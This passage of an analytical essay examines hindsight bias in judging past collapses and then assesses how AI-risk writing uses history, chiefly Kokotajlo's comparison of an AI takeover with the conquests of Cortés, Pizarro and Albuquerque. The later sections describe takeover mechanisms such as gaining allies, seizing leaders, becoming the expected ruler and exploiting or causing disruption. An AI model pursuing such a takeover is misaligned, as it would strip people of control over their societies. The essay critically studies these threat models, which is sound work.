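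Roese and Vohs also describe an experiment in which people watched a sequence of events lasting less than a minute, repeatedly estimated how it would end, and later tried to reproduce their estimates. They remembered the pattern in which their confidence had grown, but placed each increase too early. Because the sequence was so short, the size of their error is a poor guide to the size of historians' errors. But if historians make the same kind of mistake, they will tend to think a decline became obvious earlier than it did, even when they describe its stages correctly.

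The evidence is mixed on whether expertise reduces hindsight bias. The 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to less bias, but the 2004 one, which defined experts more strictly, found no connection. Roese and Vohs think that experts do better when they get clear and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do. A specialist on the end of Mycenaean Greece can't get such feedback, because it happened only once.

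Fischhoff concluded in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect either, although helping them to reconstruct past perspectives might. Blank, Musch and Pohl had found in *Hindsight Bias* (2007) that reducing it substantially usually takes a great deal of effort. They also mention a more charitable view, that the bias is a by-product of learning, because people absorb new information so readily that they can no longer remember what it was like not to have it.

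To reduce hindsight bias, Roese and Vohs recommend asking how events could have turned out differently. In one study, physicians who gave a reason for each of several possible diagnoses showed less bias about the correct one, though some remained. Two or three alternatives work best. The method can backfire if people have to produce too many, because the effort makes them seem far-fetched. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not, on average, get smaller effects, but that average combines different methods and doesn't show that this one fails.

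### How experts judge what might have happened

Historians and political scientists who explain past outcomes also have theories to defend. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) studied how professional observers of world politics judged claims that history nearly went another way, known as "close-call counterfactuals". Experts who were strongly committed to a general law of politics, and who preferred settled explanations, were more likely to reject such claims when these implied that an outcome they had already explained could easily have been different. For instance, an expert who believes that nuclear deterrence is reliable has a reason to deny that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 nearly ended in war.

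In an experiment by Tetlock and Lebow, experts judged how likely a peaceful ending to that crisis had been at each stage, and how likely a more violent one. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. But when experts thought through particular ways war could have broken out, they found violence more likely, and their answers could add up to more than 100%. Imagining alternatives therefore corrects hindsight bias but risks making those alternatives seem too likely. If a historian lists ten separate ways Rome might have survived and gives each a 10% probability, the total is 100%, which leaves no probability for its fall.

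Neither problem shows which experts were right. An expert may reject a near miss because of a rigid theory, or because the near miss really was implausible. Still, if two scholars read the same records, one who thinks that complex societies eventually take too many resources to run, or that overfarming ruins them, will probably find the signs of a particular collapse clearer than one with no such theory.

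A more direct approach is to compare judgments people wrote down at the time with later ones. *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) did this with 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, official historians chose 1,723 of them (0.09%) for a published record of American foreign policy. The researchers scored how important each cable had seemed at the time, using 22 pieces of information attached to it, such as its secrecy level and whether the sender had marked it for senior officials.

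In a sample with equal numbers of chosen and unchosen cables, the correlation between this score and a cable's chance of being chosen was 0.89. In the full collection, where unchosen cables outnumbered chosen ones by 1,132 to 1, it was 0.45. The F1 score fell much further, from 0.86 in the equal sample to 0.05 in the full collection. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cables that historians later chose with the share of chosen cables that the method flagged. Both measures fell because the full collection had far more routine cables to mistake for historic ones, not because the diplomats' judgment was worse.

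Risi and colleagues also trained a computer model on the text of cables from 1973 to 1978 and the information attached to them, then tested it on cables from 1979. The model flagged 200 of the 1979 cables, of which historians had chosen 27, or 13.5%. The diplomats' own markings flagged 770, of which historians had chosen 17, or 2.2%. The diplomats' rate is still about 25 times better than picking cables at random, since historians chose fewer than one in a thousand. People at the time clearly knew something about what would matter, but by this test nearly all of their alarms were false. Unlike the diplomats, the model had learned from historians' later choices for the earlier years.

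The comparison is probably too harsh on the diplomats. A crisis can produce hundreds of cables, and historians need only a few, so many "false alarms" may concern events that really were historic. Of the ten cables with the highest scores, eight were about major events such as the Iranian Revolution and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia. A marking of high importance also meant that someone should read the cable soon, and its author may not have been predicting what historians would think. It is also easier to recognise that a revolution matters once it has begun than to recognise a decline that takes a century.

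### When the Roman Empire ended

The philosopher Arthur Danto, whose argument Risi and colleagues set out to test, held that even a perfect observer could not tell how significant an event would be, because that depends on what happens afterwards. In 476, for example, Odoacer, a commander of barbarian troops in Italy, deposed the young emperor Romulus Augustulus, and textbooks often give this as the end of the Western Roman Empire.

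The historian Brian Croke argued in a 1983 article, *A.D. 476: The Manufacture of a Turning Point*, that the year 476 owes its importance largely to later writers in Constantinople. To people in Italy, Odoacer's deposition of Romulus Augustulus that year could easily have looked like one more change of ruler. Nine emperors had held power in the west since 455. The eastern court had never recognised Romulus and considered Julius Nepos the lawful western emperor until he died in 480. The Senate still met in Rome, and Odoacer acknowledged the authority of the eastern emperor, Zeno.

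The earliest surviving chronicle to say that the western empire perished with Romulus is by Marcellinus, who wrote in Constantinople around four decades later, though he also says, under the year 454, that the western realm fell with the murder of the general Aetius. When he wrote, no new western emperor had appeared for decades, and Gothic kings ruled Italy. People in 476 could not have known that Romulus would have no successor, so it would be unfair to fault them for not noticing that the empire had just ended.

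Some Romans recognised the western empire's decline at the time. The Vandals took Carthage in 439, and with it some of the richest tax revenue in the west. A few years later, the emperor Valentinian III admitted in a law that existing taxes could no longer feed and clothe the army. Around the same time Salvian, a priest in Gaul, wrote that the Roman state was already dead or drawing its last breath. Although 476 was only later chosen as the date of the empire's fall, the government itself knew it was short of money three decades earlier.

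Salvian's judgment looks impressive partly because it came true. In the 250s, amid plague and invasion, Cyprian, the bishop of Carthage, had written that the world had grown old and was losing its strength. The western empire lasted more than two centuries after that. A historian who quotes Salvian but not Cyprian makes contemporary warnings look more reliable than they were. The law about army pay is better evidence than either, because it records a particular shortfall and came from a government with good reason to hide it.

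### Ottoman warnings of decline

Ottoman writers issued such warnings for generations. In 1581 the official and historian Mustafa Âli finished a book of advice for the sultan, in which he complained that unqualified men were gaining high office through bribery and favour. In the early 1630s Koçi Bey, an adviser to Sultan Murad IV, blamed the empire's troubles on the decay of the old system under which cavalrymen received revenue from land in return for military service. The sultanate lasted until 1922, 341 years after Âli finished his book. Before then the Ottomans recaptured Baghdad, conquered Crete, and in 1683 besieged Vienna.

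Âli's warning was a false alarm if it meant that the empire was about to end, but if it meant that serious trouble lay ahead, he was right within about two decades, because rebellions and enormous loss of life followed around 1600. A warning without a date or a definite outcome is almost impossible to judge, and hindsight makes it easy to choose whichever reading fits. Historians who wanted to trace a long Ottoman decline could present Âli and Koçi Bey as clear-sighted witnesses to its beginning. Those who stress the empire's recovery can treat the same texts as the usual complaints of officials.

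There are good reasons to be cautious about the texts. Âli repeatedly failed to get the senior post he wanted, so his view that the wrong men were being promoted was partly personal. Writers of advice to rulers also commonly compared the present with a better past, which for many of them was the reign of Süleyman the Magnificent, from 1520 to 1566. Yet during that reign Lütfi Pasha, one of Süleyman's grand viziers, had written about the dangers of bribery and overspending. If such complaints appeared in the supposed golden age as well as in the crisis, a reader can't tell from their presence alone which of the two the empire was in.

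Some warnings may also look like false alarms only because someone acted on them. Koçi Bey addressed a sultan who tried, often brutally, to restore discipline. If that helped the empire to last, his warning was useful, and anyone who simply compared predictions with outcomes would wrongly count it as a mistake. But nobody can establish this from the empire's survival alone, because it would also have survived if the danger had never been as great as he thought.

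### Signs before the Pueblo transformations

The strongest evidence that declines give a measurable warning comes from the American Southwest. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) studied the Ancestral Puebloans, whom Diamond calls the Anasazi, between about 500 and 1300. Tree rings in the many timbers recovered from their buildings show the year each tree was felled. Tree-felling increased and then dropped sharply several times, and the low points coincided with the break-up of communities and with changes in settlement, pottery and building. Scheffer and colleagues examined five of these transformations and found signs of lost resilience before four of them.

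Their method rests on an idea called critical slowing down. A system with plenty of resilience recovers quickly from a shock, while one close to a tipping point recovers slowly. In a society, this would mean that the unrest after a bad harvest takes longer to die away. Slow recovery makes each year resemble the year before, and the statistic that measures this is called lag-1 autocorrelation. In the simplest model:

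this year's deviation from the trend = φ × last year's deviation + a new shock

If φ is 0.2, a deviation of 100 shrinks to 20 after one year and 4 after two. If φ is 0.8, it shrinks only to 80 and then 64, and about 11 remains after ten years. The fluctuations also get larger, because more of each old shock remains when new ones arrive. Their variance is the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − φ², so raising φ from 0.2 to 0.8 makes it about 2.7 times as large. A rise in both autocorrelation and variance is therefore the expected sign of lost resilience.

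Scheffer and colleagues subtracted a smooth trend from the yearly counts of felled trees, then calculated both measures over a moving window, usually of 60 years. They used Kendall's tau to check whether autocorrelation was rising. It compares every pair of dates, and equals 1 if the later value is always higher and −1 if it is always lower. Neighbouring windows share nearly all their years, so a false trend can easily appear. To allow for this, the researchers made 1,000 randomised versions of each series with the same general pattern of fluctuations. Combined across the periods, the rises in autocorrelation were stronger than expected by chance (p = 0.0038).

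That figure measures how unlikely these rises would be if resilience had not been changing in a consistent direction, assuming that the randomised series are a fair comparison. It is not the chance that an alarm would be false. It also doesn't mean that each period gave a clear signal, because five results that each had a one in ten chance of arising by accident would combine to a probability of about 0.01, though none would be convincing alone.

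The comparison may not be entirely fair, because construction was growing during the periods studied. Suppose that archaeologists can date 4 trees in an average year at the start of a period and 100 near the end, and that real building activity varies by about 20% around its trend, with an autocorrelation of 0.5 throughout. With only 4 trees, chance differences in how many timbers were cut and survived would hide most of the real pattern, and the measured autocorrelation would be about 0.07. With 100 it would be about 0.4. The variance would also rise enormously. Both warning signs would therefore appear even though resilience had not changed. Comparing the data with randomised series can't detect this problem unless those series reproduce the growing numbers. The problem may account for only some of the rise in the Pueblo data, but anyone using the method elsewhere should test for it.

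Scheffer and colleagues located the start of each collapse by looking at the graph, then cut the series at that point and measured the trend leading up to it. Each value in the moving window uses only that year and earlier ones, as a real warning would have to, but the smooth curve they subtracted also used years on both sides of each date. An observer partway through a period would not have known when it would end or how high the measure would go. Because the rise lasted for decades, even a correct alarm could have come a generation before the collapse.

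The study's main article doesn't report how often the signal would appear without a transformation following. The eight centuries can be divided into forty 20-year periods, five of which ended in a transformation. Suppose the signal appeared before four of those five. If it also appeared in 4 of the 35 other periods, half of its alarms would be correct, and the likelihood ratio would be 7. If it appeared in 20 of them, only 4 of its 24 alarms (17%) would be correct, barely more than the 12.5% from sounding the alarm in every period, and the likelihood ratio would be 1.4. The researchers could find out which case is closer by setting an alarm level from the earliest periods and applying it year by year to the rest.

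The researchers did make a version of this check for drought. Marked falls in the area suitable for growing maize occurred in every period without causing a collapse, and some were worse than those just before a transformation. Relying on drought alone would therefore have produced many false alarms. This makes the internal signs more interesting, and independent evidence that violence grew towards the end of three of the periods also supports them.

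The most dramatic change was the exception. In the late 1200s the entire remaining farming population left the Four Corners region, but the warning signs beforehand were erratic. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that climate and outside pressure played a larger part this time, though they also note that the short series may be too noisy. If their explanation is right, the method can detect a society losing resilience from within but may miss a severe shock from outside, and a community relying on it would have had no warning of this departure.

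Nobody in the thirteenth century could have calculated any of this, because the tree-ring record was compiled only in modern times. People could have noticed the violence, or noticed that quarrels after a bad harvest were lasting longer than they used to. The Pueblo study makes it more plausible that there were signs to notice, but it can't show that anyone noticed them.

### What records from the time can settle

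Hindsight bias affects how people judge a decline afterwards, but it doesn't establish whether anyone could have recognised it at the time. Assuming that every decline was unforeseeable would be as careless as assuming that all were obvious. Suppose a historian says that anyone in the western empire in 450 should have put the chance of its fall at 90%. Subtracting 11 points, the average overestimate among Fischhoff's readers, would still leave 79%. This correction is crude, and the right number might be much lower, but the bias doesn't invalidate a well-supported warning.

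The best evidence would be a dated prediction of what would happen and roughly when. Such predictions are rare, but records of what officials knew, such as tax receipts, grain stocks or army pay, can partly replace them. Readers also need the same kind of record from calmer times to judge whether the alarming figures were unusual. Ottoman complaints about bribery are weaker evidence because they began so early, as Valentinian's law would be if emperors had regularly claimed that they couldn't pay their soldiers.

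For many of the best-known collapses, no record survives of whether people recognised the decline. The last letters from Norse Greenland are about a wedding. Maya inscriptions record kings and wars but give no harvest figures, and no text written on Easter Island before 1722 records what its people thought about their trees. Pollen, bones and mud can show that a forest was shrinking or a moat was filling with plants, but not whether anyone understood what that meant. In these cases a writer has no good basis for saying either that people ignored an obvious danger or that they couldn't have seen it.

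## Which past collapses and conquests do AI risk arguments cite?

Most arguments about AI risk do not depend on past collapses. Recent writers mainly reason about how AI systems, companies and governments might behave, and if they cite history, they usually do so to illustrate a point. Conquests matter more to these arguments than collapses do. The most detailed argument from past cases compares an AI takeover with Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s, and it needs the same checks as Diamond's island cases.

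### Arguments that barely use past collapses

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in detail that people could lose control gradually. They say that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because these institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over those roles, they argue, institutions will have less reason to look after anyone. They don't cite any collapsed society in making this argument.

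"Gradual Disempowerment" presents collapse only as a safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues write that past systems depended on people, so those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Unlike Diamond, who warns that a society may collapse, they worry that a state run by AI might neglect its people and survive.

Their statement about past systems is a claim about how often something happens, but they give no count. The word "eventually" also makes it hard to test, because nearly every premodern state ended, whether or not it fed its people. A proper test would compare how long states lasted when they neglected their people and when they didn't. But the argument loses little without this claim, because it mainly requires that states depend on people now and stop doing so later.

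Their example of rentier states supports their argument better. These states live on income such as oil revenue, which Kulveit and colleagues say makes them less dependent on their citizens and less responsive to them. Researchers can test that mechanism across many countries, including exceptions such as Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil. Norway suggests that established institutions can outlast a change in incentives, at least for some decades. But its government still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes, so it is only a mild test of what might happen if a state did not need its citizens at all.

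Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, discuss collapse at length, but only as a possible future. None of the paper's twenty sections is devoted to a past society. They define irreversible civilizational collapse as the permanent loss of the capacity to preserve or restore a viable human future. None of the famous past collapses comes close to this, because human life continued elsewhere, and often in the same place.

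Sienicki and Sienicki divide a catastrophe into steps: an AI-related hazard has serious effects, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, a catastrophe follows, and recovery fails. They insist that each step needs its own evidence, and that evidence for one doesn't support the whole chain. Historians could contribute to the steps about spread and recovery, but the history of the Maya can't help anyone decide whether an AI system will escape its developers' control.

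Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses history to criticise gradual AI risk scenarios, including the account by Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario of many smaller AI harms building up until society collapses. Jedlička objects that both describe a public that hardly fights back, whereas disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811–1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines.

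Jedlička rightly calls these analogies "mainly heuristic", meaning they suggest what to look for but don't predict what will happen. A list of revolts leaves out technologies that spread without one, so it can't show how often people resist. The machine breakers also lost, and Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. So although their history is a good reason to expect conflict over AI, it gives little reason to think that conflict would keep people in control.

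### Kemp's warning and an AI guide's Easter Island

Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse* reports on an April 2026 talk there in which Luke Kemp, who compiled the dataset on the lifespans of states, connected past collapses to AI. He said that without stronger checks, technologies such as AI are more likely to accelerate problems than to solve them. He also said that the large, unequal societies he calls Goliaths shared entrenched inequality before they collapsed. In his account, wealth turned into political power, and those who held it extracted more and more until the society was hollow.

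Most large premodern states were very unequal, even in the centuries when they prospered. If inequality were entrenched in 95% of the states that collapsed and in 90% of those that survived similar pressure, the likelihood ratio would be less than 1.1, too low for inequality to be a useful warning sign.

Kemp's other claim, that more equal societies are more likely to survive crises, includes the comparison missing from his first. Peregrine's small study of climate disasters gives it some support. Kemp concludes that citizen juries, briefed by experts, should have a say in the decisions private companies now make about dangerous technologies. Ancient collapses cannot show whether AI will concentrate wealth and power, or whether juries could prevent it.

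He uses ancient Athens as an example of a society that kept its elites in check, by choosing people for public duties at random. This attractive precedent, too, was chosen for how it turned out. Athens also lost a long war to Sparta in 404 BC, and Macedon ended its democracy in 322 BC. Lotteries may have restrained the city's elites without protecting it from other states.

The ecocide account also appears in writing about AI. *The Easter Island Collapse*, one of more than 8,500 entries in the online You On AI Field Guide, states as fact that the islanders felled every tree and says that their population then appears to have fallen by 70% to 90%. It uses the story as an example of a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices produce a result that is bad for everyone. The entry mentions Hunt and Lipo's objections only after presenting the older story as settled, and it omits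 the genomic evidence against a crash of that size. Overfishing would illustrate the same dilemma and is much better documented. A single guide can't show how common this mistake is among people who write about AI.

### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) relies on past cases much more heavily. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, wrote the essay for the research group AI Impacts. He was answering people who thought an AI could take over only if it had god-like technology or more power than the rest of the world combined. He replied that small forces with modest advantages have occasionally conquered very large societies, and gave three examples.

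| Conqueror | His own troops | Target | Epidemic or civil war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–1521 | about 500 at first, about 1,000 at the end | Aztec Empire | smallpox, from 1520 |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 | Inca Empire | both |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | usually about 1,000 | ports around the Indian Ocean | neither |

Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for some months. After the inhabitants drove him out, he returned with a huge army of local allies and took the city. Pizarro invited the Inca emperor to a meeting, captured him in an ambush and gave orders through him. Albuquerque seized trading ports for Portugal from opponents who sometimes had more cannon than he did.

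Kokotajlo thinks that better technology explains only part of the invaders' success. He argues that if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors and gone home, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. He suggests that the invaders also had more diplomatic and strategic skill, mainly because they had experience of such encounters and their opponents had none. They succeeded despite knowing little about the places they invaded and fighting among themselves, as when Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him.

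He infers that better software for drones, cyberattacks, military intelligence and propaganda could be enough for an AI to win, without miraculous weapons. The conflict might also be between groups of humans. A group with AI advisers could defeat its rivals, and the advisers could end up as the real rulers. He says the cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI.

In a short talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described the mechanism more exactly. He argued that a takeover depends largely on persuading people to obey, so the conqueror never has to be stronger than everyone at once. The conqueror wins a battle, gains allies and uses them in the next one. The conqueror also tries to become the claimant whom people expect others to follow, so that obeying looks like the safe choice.

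### Did he pick only the winners?

Kokotajlo raises this objection himself and lists "I cherry-picked my case studies" as a wrong answer. He says that history has many great conquerors, but that three from one small region in one short period can't be a coincidence. He adds that the conquistadors did not have just a few successes among many failures. He says he had never heard of Albuquerque until the day he wrote the essay. He needed a third example, predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that similar conquests had happened elsewhere at around that time, and went looking for one. In the talk he says the search took about 20 minutes.

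Making a prediction and then checking it is better than choosing three favourites from memory, but this prediction was very easy to fulfil. Suppose Europeans launched 20 such expeditions, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be almost 100%. A search for one more success would therefore probably find one whether success was rare or common, so finding one is only weak evidence that success was common, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. Predicting that a randomly chosen expedition succeeded would have been a much stronger test, with a ratio of 5.

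The conquerors' shared region and period are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Spain and Portugal sent out many armed expeditions in these decades. Even with a low success rate, the two countries would have produced more famous conquerors than countries that sent few or no expeditions.

When asked about failed conquistadors at the talk, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Adding the conquests of Mexico and Peru would give two successes in 8 to 14 attempts, or 14% to 25%. The following campaigns are among the better known.

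| Campaign | Result |
|---|---|
| Albuquerque, Calicut, 1510 | repelled |
| Albuquerque, Goa, 1510 | took it, lost it, took it again |
| Albuquerque, Malacca, 1511 | took it |
| Albuquerque, Aden, 1513 | repelled |
| Albuquerque, Hormuz, 1507–1515 | subdued it, had to leave, took it on his return |
| Cortés, Mexico, 1519–1521 | conquest |
| Juan Ponce de León, Florida, 1521 | driven off, died of his wound |
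| Pedro de Alvarado, highland Guatemala, 1524 | conquest |
| Pánfilo de Narváez, Florida, 1528 | destroyed |
| Francisco de Montejo, Yucatán, 1527–1535 | withdrew twice |
| Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | conquest |
| Diego de Almagro, Chile, 1535–1537 | turned back |
| Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada, highland Colombia, 1536–1538 | conquest |
| Hernando de Soto, south-eastern North America, 1539–1543 | no conquest, about half his men died |
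| Francisco Vázquez de Coronado, south-western North America, 1540–1542 | turned back |

Narváez had already led a failed expedition to arrest Cortés in Mexico. In 1528 he marched about 300 men into Florida, and four survivors reached Mexico eight years later. De Soto had served under Pizarro in Peru, so he had the experience that Kokotajlo considers important, as well as horses, steel and more than 600 men. Publishers Weekly's review of Fernando Cervantes's history *Conquistadores* describes de Soto's trek as a search lasting several years for cities of gold "that never materialized".

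The success rate depends on which of these campaigns belong in the count.

| Rule for inclusion | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's three conquerors | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| American campaigns that found kingdoms to seize | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Albuquerque's five ports, by final result | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| All fifteen campaigns | 7 of 15 | 47% |
| All ten American campaigns | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| American campaigns, counting each abandoned attempt separately | 4 of 13 | 31% |

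The last row counts Montejo's two withdrawals separately and adds two earlier voyages on which Pizarro turned back before reaching the centre of the Inca Empire. Montejo's son conquered much of Yucatán in the 1540s, so with a later end date Montejo's failure would count as a success. All these rates are probably too high, because people remember failed expeditions only if they were dramatic.

Kokotajlo reasonably defends the 80% by pointing out that the Americas had no other empires as large as the Aztec and Inca ones, so other expeditions had no such empire to conquer. Excluding them follows Mahoney and Goertz's advice. But the excluded failures are still informative. De Soto took chiefs hostage, much as Pizarro had taken an emperor, and got food and porters but never conquered a country. Seizing a ruler seems to have worked best where millions of people were used to obeying one. With that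 condition, the cases support a narrower claim than the essay makes.

Albuquerque's plan to control the region's trade only partly succeeded, though Kokotajlo writes that he had completed it by 1513. Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, repelled him that year. The Red Sea was one of the main routes for spices to Europe, and the Portuguese never closed it for long. Albuquerque took firm control of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, only in 1515. Capturing Goa and Malacca with so few men was still remarkable.

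None of this affects the claim that such a conquest is possible, since one true case is enough to show that a conqueror need not start out stronger than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo mostly limits his conclusion to this claim, saying that small forces can "occasionally" conquer large regions. But he also concludes that takeover by a small AI "isn't as implausible" as people sometimes think. If that means more than "not impossible", it is a claim about likelihood, and failed attempts at conquest are relevant evidence.

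### Disease and a caveat that came and went

The possibility claim still depends on what happened in the three cases. Soon after the essay appeared, readers objected that it had neglected disease. One of them, Matthew Barnett, argued that smallpox and other infections from Europe were the main cause of the American conquests, and that technology and strategy mattered relatively little. Fortune (2023), reviewing Jonathan Kennedy's book *Pathogenesis*, summarises a similar argument that European diseases killed or incapacitated most of the native population, and that an outbreak in 1545 alone may have killed up to 80% of the Indigenous people of Mesoamerica.

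The 1545 epidemic came 24 years after Tenochtitlan fell, so it can't explain the conquest, though it may help explain why Spanish rule lasted. Earlier epidemics came soon enough to affect the conquests of Mexico and Peru. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan in 1520, between Cortés's expulsion and his return. In Peru, an epidemic, probably smallpox, is thought to have killed the emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and the resulting dispute over the succession led to civil war.

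Kokotajlo added a caveat in response, "In times of chaos & disruption, at least," but still thought that disease changed the conclusion very little. Even if it had cut the defenders' strength by 90%, he argued, a force that seemed to have beaten an opponent 10,000 times its size would have beaten one 1,000 times its size, which is still astonishing. Barnett answered that a state doesn't lose strength in proportion to its dead. If most people are dead, sick or nursing relatives, the harvest fails and nobody knows who is in command, so the state may be unable to fight at all.

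Barnett is right that the 90% calculation is too simple, but Kokotajlo has a good point about timing, because Cortés had seized the emperor and won over the Tlaxcalans, his most important allies, before smallpox reached the capital. However, he lost control of Tenochtitlan in mid-1520, and the lasting conquest came after the epidemic. The case shows that a small force could briefly control an empire without help from disease, but not that it could have kept control.

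Kokotajlo then took the unusual step of publishing predictions about what he would conclude from a long nineteenth-century history by William Prescott before he read it. He was 80% confident that he would give Cortés more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease. After reading it, he put the chance definitely above 10% and possibly above 50%. Writing the predictions down first was a good protection against hindsight bias, but he judged the result himself, and Prescott wrote more than a century before historians began to take epidemics seriously as a cause. The title of a recent review essay, *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, suggests that specialists are still trying to escape his influence.

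In a later note at the top of the essay, Kokotajlo withdraws the caveat, writing that after reading "three giant history books" he believes his original claims were correct. The three cases don't justify withdrawing it. Both American empires suffered an epidemic during or shortly before the conquest, and the Incas also had a civil war. Albuquerque had neither to help him, but he took ports and did not conquer the great land empires of Asia. So none of the three cases shows a small force taking and keeping a large empire without such disruption. The caveat was an improvement, and it weakens the argument only slightly, since disruption is common and an AI could wait for it or cause it.

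### Local allies and luck

The size of Cortés's force also depends on whom one counts. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors took part in the final assault on Tenochtitlan, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the attackers, and the two armies may have been about the same size. One could describe the conquest as a tiny force defeating an empire, or as a war among Mexican peoples in which one side had Spanish help.

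The historian Matthew Restall argues for something closer to the second description. His 2003 book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* is still widely used in university teaching, according to *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*. He rejects the beliefs that a few exceptional Spaniards won by themselves and that the conquest was soon complete, among other myths. He attributes the outcome mainly to disease, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons, and thinks the famous expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of these had been missing. If he is right, the conquerors' advantage was modest only in that it depended on rare conditions.

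A reader of the conquistador talk used Restall's book to make a related point. Rival peoples were already looking for allies, and after the conquest the Spanish governed largely through local elites and existing systems of tribute. The Tlaxcalans were using Cortés against an old enemy as much as he was using them, and they kept a favoured status afterwards. This fits Kokotajlo's account of takeover as a process of gaining allies, and it strengthens his suggestion that some people might help an AI to power for their own reasons. But it weakens any comparison based on how few Spaniards there were.

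The political scientist J. C. Sharman goes further in *Empires of the Weak* (2019), denying that Europeans had a general military advantage over the major powers of Asia and Africa in this period. In his view, the Portuguese survived in the Indian Ocean partly because the rulers of large land empires cared much more about territory than about the sea, and because the Portuguese usually deferred to them. On this account, Albuquerque seems to have taken a niche that the great powers had left open rather than conquered them. His victories were real, since Malacca was a rich city with a large army, but they are poor evidence about what happens when the stronger side is determined to resist.

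The surviving accounts may also exaggerate what the conquerors achieved. Americas Quarterly points out that most of what we know about these conquests comes from the Spaniards themselves. Cortés had sailed without permission and was writing to a king whose pardon he needed, so he had a strong reason to present the victory as his own work. Modern readers who consider him extraordinarily cunning are relying partly on his own account.

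In a comment soon after the essay appeared, Kokotajlo admitted to a vague worry that the conquistadors had simply been lucky, and that some selection effect explained why history contains such stories. He meant an anthropic effect, in which observers can only find themselves in a history that led to their existence. He didn't think this was plausible, though he added that the conquerors do seem lucky when one reads about them.

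Ordinary selection is a more serious possibility. Kokotajlo says that Cortés's men were nearly wiped out several times. If an expedition like theirs faced four such crises, with a 60% chance of surviving each, it would survive all four only about 13% of the time. If ten expeditions tried, one or two would succeed on average, and their leaders would be the ones everybody remembered. A historian could find good decisions at every step of the winner's story, although some of the losers had decided just as well.

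His three conquerors also took over only regions, whereas an AI takeover would involve the whole world. Another reader of the talk asked why, if each conquest makes the next one easier, nobody has ever conquered everything. One reply was that large premodern empires seem to have stopped growing at about 60 million people, and that the Mongols, who went well beyond that, split within a generation. Another was that communication and loyalty become harder to maintain as an empire grows, even though most conquests add to its strength. AI systems may not share these limits, which came from relying on messengers on horseback and ambitious generals, but three sixteenth-century conquests can't show whether they do.

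## When can a past collapse support an argument about AI risk?

A past collapse can support an argument about AI only through features the two share. Which features they must share depends on whether the writer claims that an outcome is possible, that a mechanism can produce it, that a sign predicts it, or that it happens often.

### What the past case would have to share

One true case shows that an outcome is possible, but only an outcome of the same kind. No society has ever lost control to a machine, so no past case can show that an AI takeover is possible. Past cases can only show that parts of the scenario are possible, for instance that people can lose something they depend on without anyone deciding to give it up. Support for the other parts has to come from evidence about AI.

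Past collapses were also local. In *Climate change and the threat to civilization*, Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022) distinguish three scenarios: the collapse of particular vulnerable places; a "broken world", in which many cities and some countries have collapsed and the rest are struggling; and a global collapse that leaves no functioning states. They concede that any account of how local collapses could lead to the two worse outcomes is somewhat speculative. They are writing about climate, but an argument that uses the Maya collapse to warn that AI could end civilisation has the same gap. Northern Maya cities were flourishing when the southern ones emptied. A worldwide collapse would leave no flourishing region, although a worldwide society also has far more people and knowledge to apply to a problem than any island had.

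If an argument claims that AI could cause harm through the same mechanism as a past collapse, the conditions that made the mechanism work must also hold for AI. Diamond suggested that Easter Island's forest shrank too slowly for anyone to notice, which depends on slow change and on having no record of how things used to be. This mechanism applies poorly to AI, which is changing fast enough for people to remember what it was like a few years ago, and they can also keep records. A ministry, for example, could count how many of its decisions it leaves to AI each year and compare the figures.

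However, records don't help if nobody can act on them. Valentinian III's government knew it couldn't pay its army, and the western empire fell anyway. A writer who thinks competing AI companies are in a similar position could cite this case, but would need present-day evidence that the companies see a danger and can't slow down.

A past case can also be too reassuring if the society had more time to respond than a government may have with AI. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) names the speed at which AI spreads as its key difference from nuclear technology. Making a bomb takes rare materials and complex facilities, but anyone can cheaply copy a trained AI model once its developer has released it. A state's success in repairing its canals over fifty years is therefore weak evidence about how a government would do with one year to respond.

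In an AI takeover, the AI systems would anticipate what people might do to stop them. Conquerors do this too, but droughts and exhausted soils don't, so conquests suit Kokotajlo's essay better than collapses would. Environmental collapses are a closer match for a gradual loss of control, which doesn't require an adversary.

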